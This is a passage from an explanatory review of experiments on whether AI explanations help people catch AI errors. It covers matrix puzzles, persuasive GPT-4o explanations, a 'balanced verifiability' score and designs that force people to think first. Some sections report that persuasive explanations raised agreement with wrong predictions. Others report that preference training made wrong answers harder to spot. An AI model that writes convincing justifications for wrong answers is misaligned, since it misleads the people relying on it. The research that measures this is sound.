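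The result needs repeating with more people and more questions. Each group gave 80 answers to questions that ChatGPT-5 got wrong. The group that saw its explanations recovered from the error in 38 of those answers, compared with 22 in the group that saw no explanations. The answers covered only four questions, so one or two unusually revealing explanations could account for much of the difference. No group answered without ChatGPT-5's help. The article gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for error recovery, which suggests a misprint in one of them.

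The visual puzzles show a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and people choose the panel that completes the pattern. In an experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the important areas. They could change their answer each time.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
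| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not make them any more accurate. Everyone saw the explanation last, so a third look at the puzzle may have contributed to the rise in confidence. A written explanation is also hard to use here because people have to find the shapes and work through the pattern themselves to check a sentence about how the shapes change from row to row.

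The puzzle results given earlier come from a second experiment, which compared separate groups of 20 students. Cohen and colleagues reported them in two papers, with the same figures but different conclusions. *The Persuasion Paradox* describes probabilities as significantly better than explanations for both accuracy and error recovery. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports no significant gain from adding either one to the AI's answer. The second conclusion is safer because some groups may have had harder puzzles. The researchers chose the ten puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at six out of ten with every kind of help.

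### Persuasive arguments for uncertain predictions

Some predictions can't be verified, however good the explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 crowdworkers to judge outcomes from rows of personal data. Half decided whether a person earned more than a certain amount. The other half decided whether a student had passed a course, based on facts such as weekly study time and parents' education. Two students with identical data can get different results, so no explanation based on the data can prove a prediction right.

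GPT-4o's predictions were correct about 70% of the time. For each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation that GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned the correct answer.

None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. People followed GPT-4o significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Extremely persuasive explanations had a smaller effect, perhaps because people noticed the exaggerated language. In a later, exploratory analysis, at least as much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions as with right ones.

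| | Prediction only | Neutral | Persuasive | Extremely persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who beat GPT-4o | 30.0% | 31.2% | 22.5% | 23.8% |

The differences in this table aren't statistically significant, but they don't suggest that persuasive writing helps. The experiment is also evidence against the suggestion, from Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, that explanations become useful once people receive feedback. People can learn from feedback that GPT-4o is often wrong about students, but not which students it will be right about. Marusich and colleagues ran the same prompts on newer models and compared the texts. They don't expect people to respond very differently to the newer models' texts, but they haven't tested this.

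### A score for how easily people can spot errors

Overall accuracy can hide how often readers accept a model's errors. Zhu and colleagues propose a measure called balanced verifiability, which gives errors as much weight as right answers. A reader first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing the model's justification. A reader who has the justification then judges the same answer. The first judgement sorts the answers into four groups:

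| | Judged correctly without the justification | Judged wrongly without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer right | TP | FN |
| Model's answer wrong | TN | FP |

For each group, v is the share of answers that the reader judges correctly with the justification. The score is the plain average:

v_bal = (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP) / 4

A reader who accepts every answer has a v of 1 for both groups of right answers and 0 for both groups of wrong ones, and so scores 0.5 however accurate the model is. Suppose instead that the four values are 0.95 for TP, 0.80 for FN, 0.70 for TN and 0.35 for FP. The score is then 0.70, and the low FP value shows that the justifications rarely expose errors the reader would otherwise have missed.

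Zhu and colleagues used language models as the readers for most of their tests, which covered mathematics and factual questions. Three small open-weight models scored 0.73 to 0.78 on mathematics and 0.62 to 0.69 on factual questions. More accurate models did not score higher, and the most accurate ones tended to score near the bottom. Training a model on people's preferences between answers made some errors harder to spot; for one model on school arithmetic, v_FP fell from 0.72 to 0.60.

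The researchers suspect that this training makes wrong answers sound better. A less worrying explanation is that a stronger model makes mistakes mainly on harder questions, where any reader would struggle to find them. Sorting answers by the first judgement corrects for some of this, but only roughly.

Rewriting justifications to be simpler or better organised didn't reliably help, but two methods that added new information did. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with other attempts at the same question and pointed out disagreements, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each statement and marked the doubtful ones in the text, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. The second gain is unsurprising, since readers can see from the marks where the errors are.

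As part of the study, nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, so the test showed neither harm nor benefit. On the same task, justifications improved language models' accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when the models couldn't reason before judging. Models that could reason first were already right 85.0% of the time without justifications. Justifications seem to help readers who wouldn't otherwise work through the problem.

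### The cost of checking

People may not check an explanation even when they can, because checking takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat this as a choice between doing the task alone, verifying the AI's answer, and accepting it unchecked. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake, so people should verify more often when verifying takes little effort compared with doing the task, and when a right answer is worth more to them.

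They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. When the maze was harder, people accepted fewer wrong answers if they had an explanation, and explanations that were easier to read helped more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one earned more money. The last experiment estimated how much money explanations were worth to people, who valued them more when the maze was hard and when the explanation was easy to follow.

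Vasconcelos and colleagues think that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, most people can judge a film review in the time it takes to study the highlights. Mazes are the most favourable case for their account because the check is quick and conclusive, while checking a written argument against several documents is slow and inconclusive.

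The account also helps explain the fact-checking results. At the speeds in Si and colleagues' experiment, someone could judge about 59 claims an hour with GPT-3.5's explanations and get 44 right, or judge 24 with the passages and get 17 right. Someone who wants to get through many claims therefore has little reason to read the passages. There is good reason to read them when one confident mistake would do serious harm, but people may not know which claims need it.

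Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 crowdworkers. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants had to answer first and could then change their answer after seeing the suggestion. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

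Taken together, these three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. People still accepted some wrong suggestions where they would have done better alone. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs also made people follow correct suggestions less often, so some of the improvement came from using the AI less.

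Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion should help most when people know something about the subject. Most people have some idea which foods are high in carbohydrate and can compare that with the AI's suggestion. But someone who has never heard of Joe Torre can only guess at his ranking, and has little reason to stick with that guess after reading a fluent paragraph.

An explanation can also be phrased as a question. In a 2023 experiment, Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. The AI could either tell people why an argument was flawed or ask them whether the conclusion followed from the reason given. People recognised more of the flawed statements with questions than with ordinary explanations or no help. The AI was always right, so the experiment didn't test whether questions help people notice when an AI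 is asking about the wrong thing.
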